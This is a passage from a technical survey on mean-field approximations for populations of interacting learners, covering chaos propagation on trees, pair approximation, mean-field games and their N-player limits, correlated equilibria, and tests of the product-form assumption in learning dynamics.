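An equation for one learner on a sparse network must include its neighbours, whose behaviour depends on their own neighbours, and so on. *Marginal dynamics of interacting diffusions on unimodular Galton-Watson trees* (Lacker, Ramanan and Wu, 2020) closes this chain without assuming neighbours are independent. The method is easiest to follow on an infinite line, where each particle X_i moves under the average of the pushes b from X_{i−1} and X_{i+1}, plus its own noise.

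Particle 0 and its neighbours, −1 and 1, form a group of three. Particle 0 responds only to these two neighbours, but particle 1 also responds to particle 2, which is outside the group. The proof replaces particle 2's effect on particle 1 with its expected value, given the histories of the three particles. By a theorem from filtering theory, this replacement does not change the joint distribution of the three histories.

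Finding the expected value seems to require knowing how particle 2 depends on all three. But Lacker and colleagues prove that, given the full histories of particles 0 and 1, particle 2 is independent of particle −1. So only two histories matter. Moreover, the line looks the same from every particle, so particles 0, 1 and 2 have the same joint distribution as −1, 0 and 1. The expected push from outside is therefore something one can calculate within the group:

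γ_t(x, y) = E[ b(X₀(t), X₁(t)) | X₀ followed x and X₋₁ followed y up to time t ].

Particle 1 moves with velocity ½ b(X₁, X₀) + ½ γ_t(X₁, X₀), plus noise, and particle −1 follows the same rule. The resulting local equation involves only the three particles and their joint distribution, and it has a unique solution under suitable conditions.

Once the histories of two adjacent particles are known, the noise on the far left is independent of the noise on the far right. The history of one particle would not be enough. If particle 0 moved up strongly and particle −1 wasn't pulling it up, particle 1 probably was, so learning about one neighbour gives us information about the other. Knowing only the current position of particle 0 doesn't help either, because its past positions influenced both neighbours.

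Local equations also exist for trees in which particles have more neighbours or random numbers of them. Large sparse random networks usually look like trees around a typical particle, so the equations describe their limits too. But the equations depend on whole histories, so solving them over long periods takes a lot of computation. Ramanan shows that a simplified version, based only on current opinions, agrees well with the voter simulation, but no bounds on its error are known yet. The theory for diffusions also relies on independent noise for each particle, which the gradient learners of McAvoy and colleagues lack.

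### Pair approximation

Researchers who study games on networks often use a simpler way to include correlations. Pair approximation keeps track of how often neighbours have each combination of states. For an individual in state y with neighbours in states x and z, it assumes

P(x, y, z) ≈ P(x, y) P(y, z) / P(y).

In other words, the neighbours are independent of each other once the state of the middle individual is known. If x and y were also independent, this would reduce to the product form.

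*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) applies this approximation to Q-learners, who keep running estimates of how well each action pays, on a network where everyone has four neighbours. When a cooperator with j cooperating neighbours switches to defection, the network loses j pairs of cooperators and gains 4 − j pairs of defectors. The approximation gives the probability of each j, so the equations for pairs form a closed system. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) instead replaces the neighbours' action probabilities with population averages, which removes all local correlations.

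The best-known result from pair approximation is a rule for when natural selection favours cooperation on a network. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) considers players with d neighbours each. For each neighbour, a cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b. At every step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to replace it with a copy of themselves. Players with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to win. Selection then favours cooperation in a large population if b/c > d. If the randomly chosen player can instead survive and keep its own strategy, the threshold is d + 2.

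The correlations of the voter model explain the first threshold. When payoffs have little effect, the winner is chosen almost at random from the vacancy's neighbours, so the correlation is ρ = 1/(d − 1) between neighbours and ρ² between players two links apart. When a cooperator competes for a vacancy, a randomly chosen competitor for it is the cooperator itself with probability 1/d and otherwise a player two links away. The average correlation between the cooperator and the competitors is therefore 1/d + ρ²(d − 1)/d = ρ, so the cooperator's extra cost relative to the average competitor is proportional to c(1 − ρ).

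A cooperator has an advantage because its neighbours are more likely to cooperate than its competitors' neighbours are. The correlation with the cooperator is ρ for its neighbours but only 2ρ/d for the average competitor's neighbours. The extra benefit is proportional to b(ρ − 2ρ/d), and it exceeds the extra cost exactly when b/c > d. The product form treats neighbours as independent, so it leaves out this advantage entirely.

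Pair approximation assumes that the network has no loops. On a lattice, two neighbours of a player may be neighbours of each other or share another neighbour, and then they are not independent given that player's strategy. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found a case where these loops matter. In their volunteer's dilemma, a player and its d neighbours all receive a benefit if at least one of them volunteers, at a cost to the volunteer. For d = 6, pair approximation predicts that selection favours volunteering if the benefit is at least about 6.7 times the cost, compared with 7 times in a large population without a network.

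Peña and colleagues checked such predictions by simulating populations of 100 players, with ten million runs for each estimate. The predictions were accurate on random networks in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. On lattices and rings where players had six or more neighbours, the approximation predicted that the network would help volunteers, but in the simulations volunteering required a higher ratio of benefit to cost than it did without a network.

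## Players who optimise: equilibria of large games

The learners discussed so far react to partners or neighbours by a rule fixed in advance. Commuters choosing a route, or traders choosing when to sell, also try to foresee what everyone else will do. Their rule of behaviour must therefore be found by solving the game, and it can change with the number of players. The usual theorems on propagation of chaos assume a rule fixed in advance, so they do not apply directly to such players.

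### Best response and consistency

In these games each player has a state, such as a position or an amount of capital, and chooses a policy, a rule for changing the state over time. The pair distribution is now the joint distribution of two players' states. Each player wants to minimise a cost that depends on its own state and actions and on the empirical distribution of all players' states. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own policy.

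In the mid-2000s Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Malhamé and Caines, proposed replacing the other players with a flow μ, which gives a distribution of states μ_t for every time t up to a final time T. In Arnese and Lacker's version, a typical player controls its velocity α, and its state follows

dX_t = α_t dt + √2 σ dB_t,

where the last term is the player's own noise. Write J(α, μ) for the expected cost of the policy α against the flow μ. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (μ, α) that meets two conditions:

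- Best response: α minimises J(·, μ) while μ stays fixed.
- Consistency: μ_t is the distribution of X_t when the player uses α.

The player can treat μ as fixed because one player among infinitely many can't change it. In equilibrium, the flow everyone expects must be the one their best responses produce.

*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) studies an example that we can solve by hand. Each player is in state +1 or −1 and can switch at any rate a, at a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. At the final time T, a player in state x incurs a cost of −Mx, where M is the average state of the others, so every player wants to end up in the majority.

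Suppose a player expects M to be positive. Ending in −1 costs 2M more than ending in +1, so a player in +1 stays there. For a player in −1, let z(t) be the expected extra cost of being there at time t instead of in +1. Switching at rate a costs a²/2 and removes this disadvantage at rate az, so the best choice is a = z. It follows that z′ = z²/2 with z(T) = 2M, and therefore

z(t) = 2M / (1 + M(T − t)).

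A player who starts in −1 is still there at time T with probability 1/(1 + MT)². If the average state at the start is m, a share (1 − m)/2 of the players starts in −1, and consistency requires

M = 1 − (1 − m)/(1 + MT)².

A mirror-image equation holds for negative M. With T = 2 and 60% of the players starting in +1 (m = 0.2), there are three solutions.

| Final average state M | Share in +1 at the end | Average cost per player |
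|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 95% | −0.64 |
| −0.067 | 47% | 0.00 |
| −0.830 | 8% | −0.46 |

Each solution is self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the initial minority to win, enough players switch to make it win. If T is below about 1.02, there is too little time for enough players to switch, and the only solution is the one in which the majority grows.

### Near-equilibria and exact equilibria

Two different claims can connect a mean-field equilibrium with an N-player game. One is that the mean-field policy is nearly an equilibrium when N players use it. The other is that the exact equilibria of the N-player game approach a mean-field equilibrium as N grows.

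In the two-state game, the first claim holds for all three solutions. Suppose every player uses the policy from one of these solutions. Each player's switching rate depends only on time and its own state, so players who start independently remain exactly independent. For any player, the average final state of the others then has expected value M and variance at most 1/(N − 1). Even a player who knew this average in advance could lower its expected cost by only about 1/N, because its policy is already optimal for M and the gain from adjusting to a small deviation from M is proportional to the square of the deviation. In more general games, the possible gain is typically of order 1/√N.

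The second claim can hold for only one of the three solutions. For each N, the game has a single symmetric Nash equilibrium in which players choose their switching rates based on everyone's current state, and the sequence of these equilibria can't approach three different limits. Cecchin and colleagues prove that from a 60–40 start the sequence approaches the solution with M = 0.898.

For the first claim, independent initial states matter because they make the empirical distribution start close to the one the policy assumes. Dealing the states from a shuffled deck with the assumed proportions would work equally well. A shared coin toss that starts half of the runs at 60–40 and the rest at 40–60 would not, because a policy for the average start, 50–50, can be a poor response to either. The second claim is harder to prove, and its proof uses independence at a later stage.

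### The master equation

Let vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) be player i's expected remaining cost at an exact equilibrium of N players, when the players are at positions x₁, …, x_N at time t. Each player moves to lower its own cost, so the functions vᵢ determine everyone's movements, and these movements determine the functions. This gives N coupled equations, called the Nash system. Their solutions change with N and depend on all N positions, and for a decade mathematicians lacked the estimates needed to take the limit as N grows, except in special cases.

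Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, approached the problem from the limit. Let U(t, x, m) be the expected remaining cost of a player at position x when infinitely many others have distribution m. To find it, solve the mean-field game that starts from m at time t and read off the cost for a player at x. This works only if the game has a unique solution. Uniqueness follows if the costs are monotone, which means that

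∫ (F(x, m) − F(x, m′)) (m − m′)(dx) ≥ 0

for any two distributions m and m′, where F(x, m) is the cost of being at x. Roughly, players dislike crowded places. (In the two-state game they like them.) For smooth, monotone costs, Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that U is smooth and is the only solution of the master equation, which describes how U changes with time, position and distribution.

They then put the empirical distribution of the other N − 1 players in place of m and insert U into the Nash system. Moving one other player changes this distribution only by order 1/N, so U solves the system up to a small remainder. Comparing it with the exact solution gives

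(1/N) Σᵢ | vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) − U(t, xᵢ, m_N) | ≤ C/N,

where m_N is the empirical distribution of the positions. This bound holds for every arrangement of the players, so it needs no assumption about how they came to be there.

If the players' starting positions are independent draws from one distribution, each player's path stays within an expected distance of C · N^(−1/(d+8)) of a comparison player's path, where N is the number of players and d is the number of dimensions. The comparison players are independent of each other, or independent given any common noise. The rate is slow because the proof relies on how well N random points represent a distribution in d dimensions. Even in one dimension, N^(−1/9) is 0.46 for a thousand players and 0.1 for a billion.

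Monotonicity is needed only to make U smooth, so the comparison with the Nash system works whenever the master equation has a smooth solution, for example when T is small enough. In the N-player game, each player may observe every other player individually, but in the limit a player needs to know only the distribution.

### The sharper rate and what it requires

Arnese and Lacker improve the estimate for paths by splitting the error in two. They introduce an intermediate population whose members move according to U, evaluated at their actual empirical distribution. Earlier work had shown that an equilibrium player's path differs from its intermediate counterpart by at most C/N on average, so the paths of k players together differ by at most Ck/N.

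The members of the intermediate population follow a rule that no longer changes with N. They are ordinary interacting particles, and the hierarchy method applies to them. It shows that the joint distribution of k of them is within order k/N of a product. Adding the two errors gives

W₁(k equilibrium players, k independent mean-field players) ≤ Ck/N,

where W₁ measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance refers to whole paths up to time T. Previous estimates were of order √(k/N).

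The theorem assumes that players start independently from a distribution with thin tails, and that the noise is independent across players. Its most demanding condition is that the gradient of U must have the six bounded derivatives required by Arnese and Lacker's bound for particles. The earlier results they cite provide only two derivatives with respect to the distribution. Arnese and Lacker give sufficient conditions for all six only when T is small. They expect monotone costs to be enough for any T, but do not prove this. An analogous theorem holds, under similar conditions, for players who cooperate to minimise a common cost.

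In the two-state game, U isn't even continuous when T exceeds 1/2. For T = 2, a player in +1 has an expected cost of −0.87 if slightly more than half of the others are also in +1, and −0.23 if slightly fewer than half are. The cost jumps because, near an even split, an arbitrarily small change in the population can change which state ends up with the majority.

### When chance selects the equilibrium

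Cecchin and colleagues avoid this jump by proving that, in the N-player equilibrium, a player who agrees with the majority never switches. A majority can therefore only grow, and the population never crosses the point where U jumps. U is smooth away from that point, so the comparison with the Nash system still works. If the players start independently and each is in +1 with a probability other than 1/2, their paths are within C/√N of those of independent players, so chaos propagates even though the mean-field game has several solutions.

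The constant C grows without limit as the starting probability approaches 1/2. Suppose that probability is 0.51. With 1,000 players, −1 has the initial majority in about a quarter of runs and keeps it. With 10,000 players this happens in about 2% of runs, and with a million practically never.

At exactly 1/2, chance decides which state has the initial majority, however large the population is. Cecchin and colleagues expect the limit to be random here, with each of the two lopsided solutions occurring with probability 1/2. They report that Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom proved this for a related game with continuous states. With T = 2, the final average would be 0.866 or −0.866. Each player would be equally likely to end in either state but, as in the naming game, the players' final states would be dependent despite their independent starts, with a covariance of 0.866² = 0.75 between any two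 players.

Which mean-field solutions arise as limits of N-player equilibria depends on the game. In the 60–40 example, it is the one with the lowest average cost, but in Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's game, a solution that does not arise as a limit has a lower cost for the typical player. Nutz, San Martin and Tan found that, in games where players choose when to stop, some mean-field solutions are always limits of N-player equilibria, some may be, and others cannot be. For a broad class of noisy games, Lacker proved that every limit is a mean-field solution in a wider sense that allows μ to be random. If there is only one solution in the ordinary sense, this randomness disappears. With a finite set of actions, the mean-field game can have a unique solution while the N-player game has several equilibria, some of which do not converge to it.

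### Signals from a mediator

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium deliberately allows players' policies to depend on one another. A mediator draws a policy for every player from a joint distribution that all the players know, and tells each player only its own policy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from its recommendation after hearing it. A traffic light acts as the mediator for two drivers at a crossing. If the recommendations are independent, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise separately.

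Bonesini, Campi and Fischer (2022), in *Correlated equilibria for mean field games with progressive strategies*, extend the idea to large populations with finitely many states and time steps. The mediator's draw can affect the whole population, so the flow μ can be random. A player who departs from the recommendation can observe the population's past movement, which can reveal something about the others' recommendations. Bonesini and colleagues prove that suitable mean-field solutions of this kind give approximate correlated equilibria for N players, and construct an example in which the flow is random.

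For example, in the two-state game with T = 2 and an even split, the mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends to everyone the equilibrium policy for M = 0.866 or for M = −0.866. Since both are equilibria, nobody gains by disobeying. The final states of two players have covariance 0.75, which here comes from the coin rather than from a chance imbalance at the start. Given the result of the toss, the players are independent.

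In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear anything. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal coarse correlated equilibria in mean field games*, describe one by a recommended action λ_t and a random flow μ. Consistency now reads

μ_t = distribution of (X_t, λ_t) given μ,

and following λ must cost no more than any policy chosen without information about μ. If players are independent given the flow, their pair distribution is a mixture of products, as with any shared cause.

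In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to opt out before they hear the mediator's recommendation, so the mediator can use plans that a correlated equilibrium rules out. In the two-state game, it can tell players on the losing side to switch faster than they would choose to. The best such plan moves the final average to 0.957 or −0.957 and lowers the average cost from −0.549 to −0.602. A player who opts out before the toss expects an average of zero and can do no better than a cost of 0, so everyone prefers to commit. After hearing the recommendation, however, a player could save about 0.03 on average by responding selfishly, so the plan is not a correlated equilibrium.

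Random flows do not require more than one mean-field equilibrium. Campi and colleagues point out that a game with a unique mean-field equilibrium can have infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria, and that some games have coarse correlated equilibria but no mean-field equilibrium. They therefore let the mediator choose among the coarse correlated equilibria according to its own goal, and give an algorithm whose error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of iterations, not the number of players.

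Such equilibria can also arise without a mediator. A player has no regret if no single fixed action would have done better on average than the actions it took. When all players learn this way, their play averaged over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Even if players choose independently at each step, their actions can be dependent in the time average, as when the population cycles.

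### Learning an equilibrium in a finite population

Many learning algorithms for mean-field games assume a simulator that can set the population to any desired distribution. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, instead let N players learn during one continuous run. The players keep their policies fixed for a while and estimate from experience how good each action is in each state. All of them then shift probability towards the better actions, with a penalty for large changes and a bonus for keeping the policy random. After enough rounds, the expected distance between a player's policy π and the mean-field equilibrium policy π* satisfies

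E‖π − π*‖ ≤ ε + O(1/√N).

More experience reduces ε, but only more players reduce the second term, which arises because the population the players observe differs from its mean-field limit. If a central controller gives everyone the same policy, the number of time steps needed grows roughly as 1/ε². Players who learn separately may need more steps because their policies diverge by chance.

The initial states can be arbitrary, even completely dependent. Instead of independence, Yardim and colleagues assume that the population settles into a stable distribution under any fixed policy and that a player can get from any state to any other, so the effect of the initial states dies away. The bonus for randomness also has to be strong enough, and it makes π* differ from the equilibrium of the original game by an amount that doesn't vanish as N grows.

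Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, let players follow different policies rather than aim for a common one. Each player treats the others as part of the environment. If players can observe the distribution of states, play reaches a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's policy is nearly optimal given what that player has learned, but not necessarily under the true costs.

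When the population does not settle, the error can grow quickly with the number of time steps H. In *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) study games in which a player earns between 0 and 1 at each step. Let L be the factor by which one step can enlarge the difference between two population distributions. If the players are all alike, none of them can gain more than a constant times

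(H²/√N) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1})

by abandoning the mean-field policy. Nobody can earn more than H in total, so the bound is informative only when it is below H. The table gives the population size at which this happens, with the constant set to 1.

| Steps H | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 625 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 10,000 | 105 million |
| 20 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 440 trillion |

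Yardim and He cite matching lower bounds, which apply even when all players are alike, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth in general. As in the naming game, an initial chance deviation of about 1/√N can grow at every step. If it doubles each time, it becomes large after about five steps with a thousand players and ten with a million. The players are then following a policy designed for a population that no longer resembles their own.

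If the players differ, further errors remain even as N grows. Differences in rewards add an error proportional to H, and differences in how states change add one that can grow exponentially with H when L exceeds 1.

### Players who see the population imperfectly

A large population does not by itself make each player negligible. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) considers N players who leave at random times. A newcomer replaces each one and makes a single irreversible choice, anticipating how later newcomers will respond. In one example, newcomers choose whether to contribute to a public good at a cost c. Contributing is never worthwhile for someone who has no influence on others. But suppose newcomers observe the population perfectly and discount the future at rate r. If c is below 1/(2 + r), there is an equilibrium in which they contribute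 exactly when everyone else does, so a single free rider ends all further contributions, however large N is.

Iijima and Oyama rule this out by letting newcomers see only a noisy signal, such as the choices of a few randomly sampled players. One player's choice changes the population shares by 1/N and the signal probabilities by at most a constant times 1/N. Newcomers' average response therefore varies smoothly with the population, whatever policy they use. For any ε and T, the probability that the shares ever differ from the mean-field path by ε or more before time T is at most e^{−CN} once N is large enough, where C is the same for all policies and starting shares.

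This uniformity matters because the number of equilibria can grow with N, and a separate bound for each policy might require a different population size for each. The bound also doesn't assume that players start independently, since the mean-field path begins from the actual initial shares.

Without the noise, the approximation can fail at a threshold. Suppose newcomers choose action 1 exactly when at least a share κ of the population plays it. A population that starts at κ then moves towards one action or the other at random, even when N is large.

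Noise can also eliminate all but one equilibrium. Iijima and Oyama show this for small noise and large N when players are patient and choose between two actions, each of which becomes more attractive as more people choose it. In the remaining equilibrium, everyone chooses the action that would be best if all population shares were equally likely. N must be large enough for the given noise level, because for any fixed N, the other equilibria return when the noise is small enough.

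## Mean-field equations for learners compared with simulations

Researchers usually check a mean-field equation for learners by simulating a finite population, often of 1,000, and comparing its curves with the simulated ones. Most of the equations below come from Shuyue Hu and co-authors. The equations cover different learning rules, but in each, a density of learners flows through the space of strategies at a velocity that depends on the density itself. The curves usually match well, but most show averages, which can match even when two learners in the same population are strongly dependent.

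### Q-learning in symmetric games

A Q-learner keeps a number Q_j for each action j, its estimate of what the action pays. Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, let each learner choose an action, play it against m randomly chosen opponents and receive the average payoff r. The learner then updates only the action it used, from Q_j to (1 − η)Q_j + ηr. It chooses action j with probability

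x_j(Q) = e^{τQ_j} / Σₖ e^{τQₖ},

so a larger τ favours the better-looking action more strongly. The Q-values fix how the learner plays, so they are its strategy.

Let u_j(Q′) be the expected payoff of action j against an opponent with Q-values Q′. For small η, the density p of one learner's Q-values then obeys

∂p(Q)/∂t = −η Σ_j ∂/∂Q_j { x_j(Q) [ ∫ u_j(Q′) p₂(Q, Q′) dQ′ − Q_j p(Q) ] },

where p₂ is the pair density. Putting p(Q)p(Q′) in place of p₂ gives the mean-field equation:

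∂p(Q)/∂t = −η Σ_j ∂/∂Q_j { p(Q) x_j(Q) [ ū_j − Q_j ] }, with ū_j = ∫ u_j(Q′) p(Q′) dQ′.

Hu and colleagues reach this equation without writing down p₂. They replace a learner's opponents with one fictitious opponent who plays the population's mean policy, and then replace the mean policy with its expected value "by the law of large numbers". Independent initial strategies justify this last step at time 0. At later times it would have to follow from propagation of chaos, but Hu and colleagues assume it.

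The simulations used 1,000 learners, η = 0.1, τ = 2 and 100 runs for each setting. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, hawk–dove and "choosing sides", in which players earn 1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. The average Q-values and policies generally overlapped with the solution of the equation, including for three other starting distributions in the stag hunt.

Results with m = 50 opponents per step matched those with m = 999. This makes sense because a randomly chosen opponent plays the mean policy on average, so a smaller m only makes the payoffs noisier. The study did not simulate random pairing (m = 1).

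### One equation for many learning rules

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* extends the approach to any rule under which a learner's parameters x change at a rate f that depends on x, the learner's reward and information that everyone shares. Leaving out the shared information, the equation is

∂p(x, t)/∂t = −Σ_j ∂/∂x_j [ p(x, t) f_j(x, g(x, t), t) ].

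The equation implicitly assumes the product form through g, which makes the reward a fixed function of the learner's own parameters and the time. In these games the reward also depends on how many others choose each action, and that number varies from run to run, so writing the reward as g(x, t) assumes that this variation has disappeared. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* takes an infinite population as a working assumption and defines p as the limit of the empirical distribution. For the limit to persist, it requires all learners to follow the same rule with the same settings. This requirement would not be enough without the fixed reward function, since the copiers all follow the same rule too.

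The simulations again used 1,000 learners and 100 runs per setting. They covered Q-learning, gradient ascent and Cross learning, in which a learner shifts probability towards its last action in proportion to the reward. In one game, learners choose between Mac and Windows, and Mac pays more once a third of the population uses it. When about 28% chose Mac at the start, the Cross learners and gradient learners all ended up with Windows, but the Q-learners ended up with Mac. The equation reproduced both outcomes. In another game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than 60% of the population go. The equation tracked attendance even when the threshold dropped to 20% partway through and later rose to 50%.

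Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, return to Q-learning and allow other ways of choosing actions. Their equation has the same form as the 2019 one and sets the share of the population using each action equal to its expected value, E[x_j(Q)]. They too define the density as the limit of the empirical distribution, so they assume factorisation from the start.

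The mean-field equation differs from the older replicator equation, which tracks only the probabilities of the actions and treats learners as if they updated every action's Q-value at every step. Probabilities alone don't determine how a learner's behaviour will change. A learner with Q-values (0, 0) and one with (1, 1) both choose each action with equal probability, but if each takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, only the learner with (0, 0) comes to prefer it.

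In one setting, about a quarter of the learners started with a product that gives a higher payoff once 20% use it, but its share fell for around 50 steps before it rose. The new equation reproduced this dip, while the replicator equation predicted a quick rise. In a game whose payoffs changed over time, the replicator equation predicted that the population would settle on the first action, but all 100 runs settled on the second.

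These results are good evidence for the new description of a single learner. They have little bearing on factorisation, because both equations treat the population share as the same in every run. Hu and colleagues caution that their equation may be inaccurate for populations of only a few dozen, or when the density of Q-values is not smooth.

### Beliefs and regrets

In smooth fictitious play, learners form beliefs about how others play and usually, but not always, choose the action that looks best. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games*, study several large populations connected in a network. Each learner observes the mean play x̄ᵢ of every neighbouring population i and adjusts its belief μᵢ about that population. If λ is the weight of the initial belief, the density of beliefs obeys

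∂p(μᵢ, t)/∂t = −∇ · [ p(μᵢ, t) (x̄ᵢ − μᵢ)/(λ + t + 1) ].

x̄ᵢ is the average of the learners' responses over a product of belief densities, one for each neighbour of population i. Hu and colleagues justify this product by noting that agents keep separate beliefs about different populations. But separate beliefs can still be correlated, for example if some learners are optimistic about everyone. Suppose a learner's belief about each of two neighbours adds either 0 or 2 to the score of an action, with equal probability, and the learner chooses the action with probability 1/(1 + e^{−score}). Learners then choose it 81% of the time on average if the two beliefs are independent, but only 74% of the time if the beliefs always agree.

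This product combines different beliefs of one learner, so it isn't the factorisation of two learners' strategies. The factorisation of strategies is used when the expected mean play replaces the actual mean play, as in the Q-learning models. With only two populations, each learner has a single neighbour, so correlation between its beliefs isn't an issue.

In the main simulations, two populations play a stag hunt in which hunting stag is better if the other player does so with probability above 1/3. Both populations started with an average belief in stag of 0.3, but the variance was 0.01 in one and 0.0005 in the other. The population with more varied beliefs learned to hunt stag, and the more uniform one learned to hunt hare. Variety helps because unusually optimistic learners become much more likely to hunt stag, while unusually pessimistic ones are unlikely to do so anyway.

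Hu and colleagues show the predicted and simulated distributions of beliefs side by side, which is a stricter test than comparing means. An earlier version of the work, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, compares mean beliefs and mean strategies and also finds a close match.

They also prove from the equation that the variance of beliefs falls in proportion to 1/t² for large t. This part needs no mean-field equation. Learner k's update is

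(λ + t + 1) μ(k, t + 1) = (λ + t) μ(k, t) + x̄(t),

and all learners with beliefs about the same population observe the same x̄(t). Subtracting the updates of two learners removes x̄(t), so after t steps their difference is exactly λ/(λ + t) times what it was at the start. This holds for any number of learners, however dependent they are. A simulation in which the variance falls as predicted therefore confirms the update rule but doesn't test factorisation.

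Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, derive a similar equation for regret matching. A learner's regret for an action is the average amount by which that action would have paid more than the learner's actual policy. Learners favour actions with high regret. If Rᵢ denotes the regrets of a learner in population i, then

∂p(Rᵢ, t)/∂t = −∇ · [ p(Rᵢ, t) (r̄ᵢ − Rᵢ)/t ],

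where r̄ᵢ is the current regret averaged over a product of the densities of population i and its neighbours. Hu and colleagues say that the joint density factorises because agents "hold separate regrets". The copiers hold separate strategies too, and theirs are identical. The paper also treats the mean policy as having zero variance, which amounts to assuming factorisation in a large population.

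The simulations used 100 learners per population and 50 runs for each of six two-population games. The mean policies followed the predictions and settled at the predicted equilibria. These predictions came from a simplified version of the equation that keeps only the mean and variance of the regrets, so the comparison also tests that simplification. In further simulations on small-world networks of populations, regrets became uniform within each population, more slowly when they started out more varied.

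### From defection to cooperation

In this group, only McAvoy and colleagues derive the product form from independent initial strategies. They solved their advection equation on a grid of 50 by 50 cells for reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move, and compared the resulting mean payoff with that of 1,000 simulated learners who could all meet each other.

The mean payoff first falls, because most partners do not reward cooperation early on, and then rises as the remaining reciprocators draw the defectors back to cooperation. After 400 steps, much of the population has moved towards unconditional defection. By 3,000 steps many learners are moving away from it, and after 10,000 steps the mean payoff is close to its maximum of 3.

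The payoff predicted by the equation stays close to the simulated payoff throughout, but ends slightly below 3. McAvoy and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the grid. Solving the equation again with 100 intervals per probability would test this, because an error caused by the grid should shrink on a finer grid.

The mean payoff is a better quantity to compare than an average strategy because it is an integral over the pair distribution. If the single-learner distributions also match, a match in expected mean payoff implies that the product form causes little error in the payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compare only the payoffs, so an error in the single-learner distribution could in principle cancel an error in the product form, though it would be a coincidence if this lasted through both the fall and the rise.

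### What a matching average leaves open

| Learning rule | Basis for the product form | Learners simulated | Quantities compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (2019) | Assumed, citing the law of large numbers | 1,000 | Mean Q-values and policies |
| Several rules (2020) | Assumed through a fixed reward function | 1,000 | Mean probability of an action |
| Q-learning (2022) | Assumed through a fixed population share | 1,000 | Share using an action |
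| Smooth fictitious play (2023) | Assumed | Two populations | Belief distributions, mean beliefs and strategies |
| Regret matching (2025) | Assumed, citing separate regrets | 100 per population | Mean policies |
| Selfish gradient learning | Derived for an infinite population | 1,000 | Mean payoff |

A good fit is some evidence for the product form. The exact equation for one learner contains the pair distribution, so an error in the product form usually changes the predicted single-learner distribution and makes the mean-field and simulated curves differ, though not always.

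In the game of choosing sides, suppose again that τ = 2 and η = 0.1, and that both sides start with the same distribution of Q-values. By symmetry, the average probability of choosing left stays at 0.5 in the mean-field equation. In a finite population, one side gets slightly ahead by chance, and near an even split its lead grows by about 5% per step. Eventually nearly all learners choose that side with a probability of about 0.98. Each side wins in half of the runs, so the mean-field value of 0.5 matches the average over runs but not the outcome of a typical run.

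The average probability of choosing left over many runs is still 0.5, as the equation predicts, and in the long run the average Q-values match too. But the probabilities with which two learners choose left have a covariance of about 0.23, and the true mean payoff is about 0.92, while the product form gives 0. Comparing only average Q-values and policies would not reveal this error.

The published simulations did not include such ties. In the 2019 version of choosing sides, the average Q-value for one side started 0.2 higher than for the other. This lead was more than 60 times its standard deviation between runs, so chance differences in the starting values could not have changed the winner. In the Mac and Windows game, the Cross learners' average probability of choosing Mac started 0.05 below the threshold, or about 17 standard deviations. The good fits are therefore evidence about populations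 whose starting distribution already determines the outcome.

### A direct test

Factorisation is a property of the distribution over many repeated runs, so a test has to compare runs. The test uses a number g that depends on a learner's strategy, such as its probability of cooperating in the first round, and proceeds as follows.

1. Simulate many independent runs, drawing new starting strategies and new pairings each time. Also redraw anything the learners share, if the probabilities in question treat it as random.
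2. At a fixed time, record g for learner 1 and learner 2 in each run, and the population's average G.
3. Calculate the covariance C between the two learners' values across runs, the variance v of a single learner's value, and the variance of G.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for several population sizes, keeping the learning rate and the time fixed.

Two labelled learners give a direct estimate of C, but a noisy one. With 100 runs and nearly independent learners, its typical error is about 0.1v. This is far too large to detect a covariance of order v/N when N is 1,000. The population average uses all pairs at once. For exchangeable learners,

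N · Var(G) = v + (N − 1)C.

With 100 runs, the estimate of Var(G) is typically off by about 14%. If v is well estimated from all the learners, the resulting error in C is about 0.00014v for N = 1,000, about 700 times smaller than with two labelled learners. The Q-learning studies ran 100 simulations per setting, so they could have done this test at N = 1,000 without new runs. The 2022 paper plots the standard deviation of the simulated shares in one figure but does not compare it with the value for independent learners.

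The table shows N · Var(G) for some populations from earlier examples and one new population. In the first three, g is 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. For the averaging learners, g is the strategy itself, initial strategies are uniformly distributed, and η = 0.1.

| Population | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Correlation of two learners at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner tosses its own coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
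| Shuffled cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |
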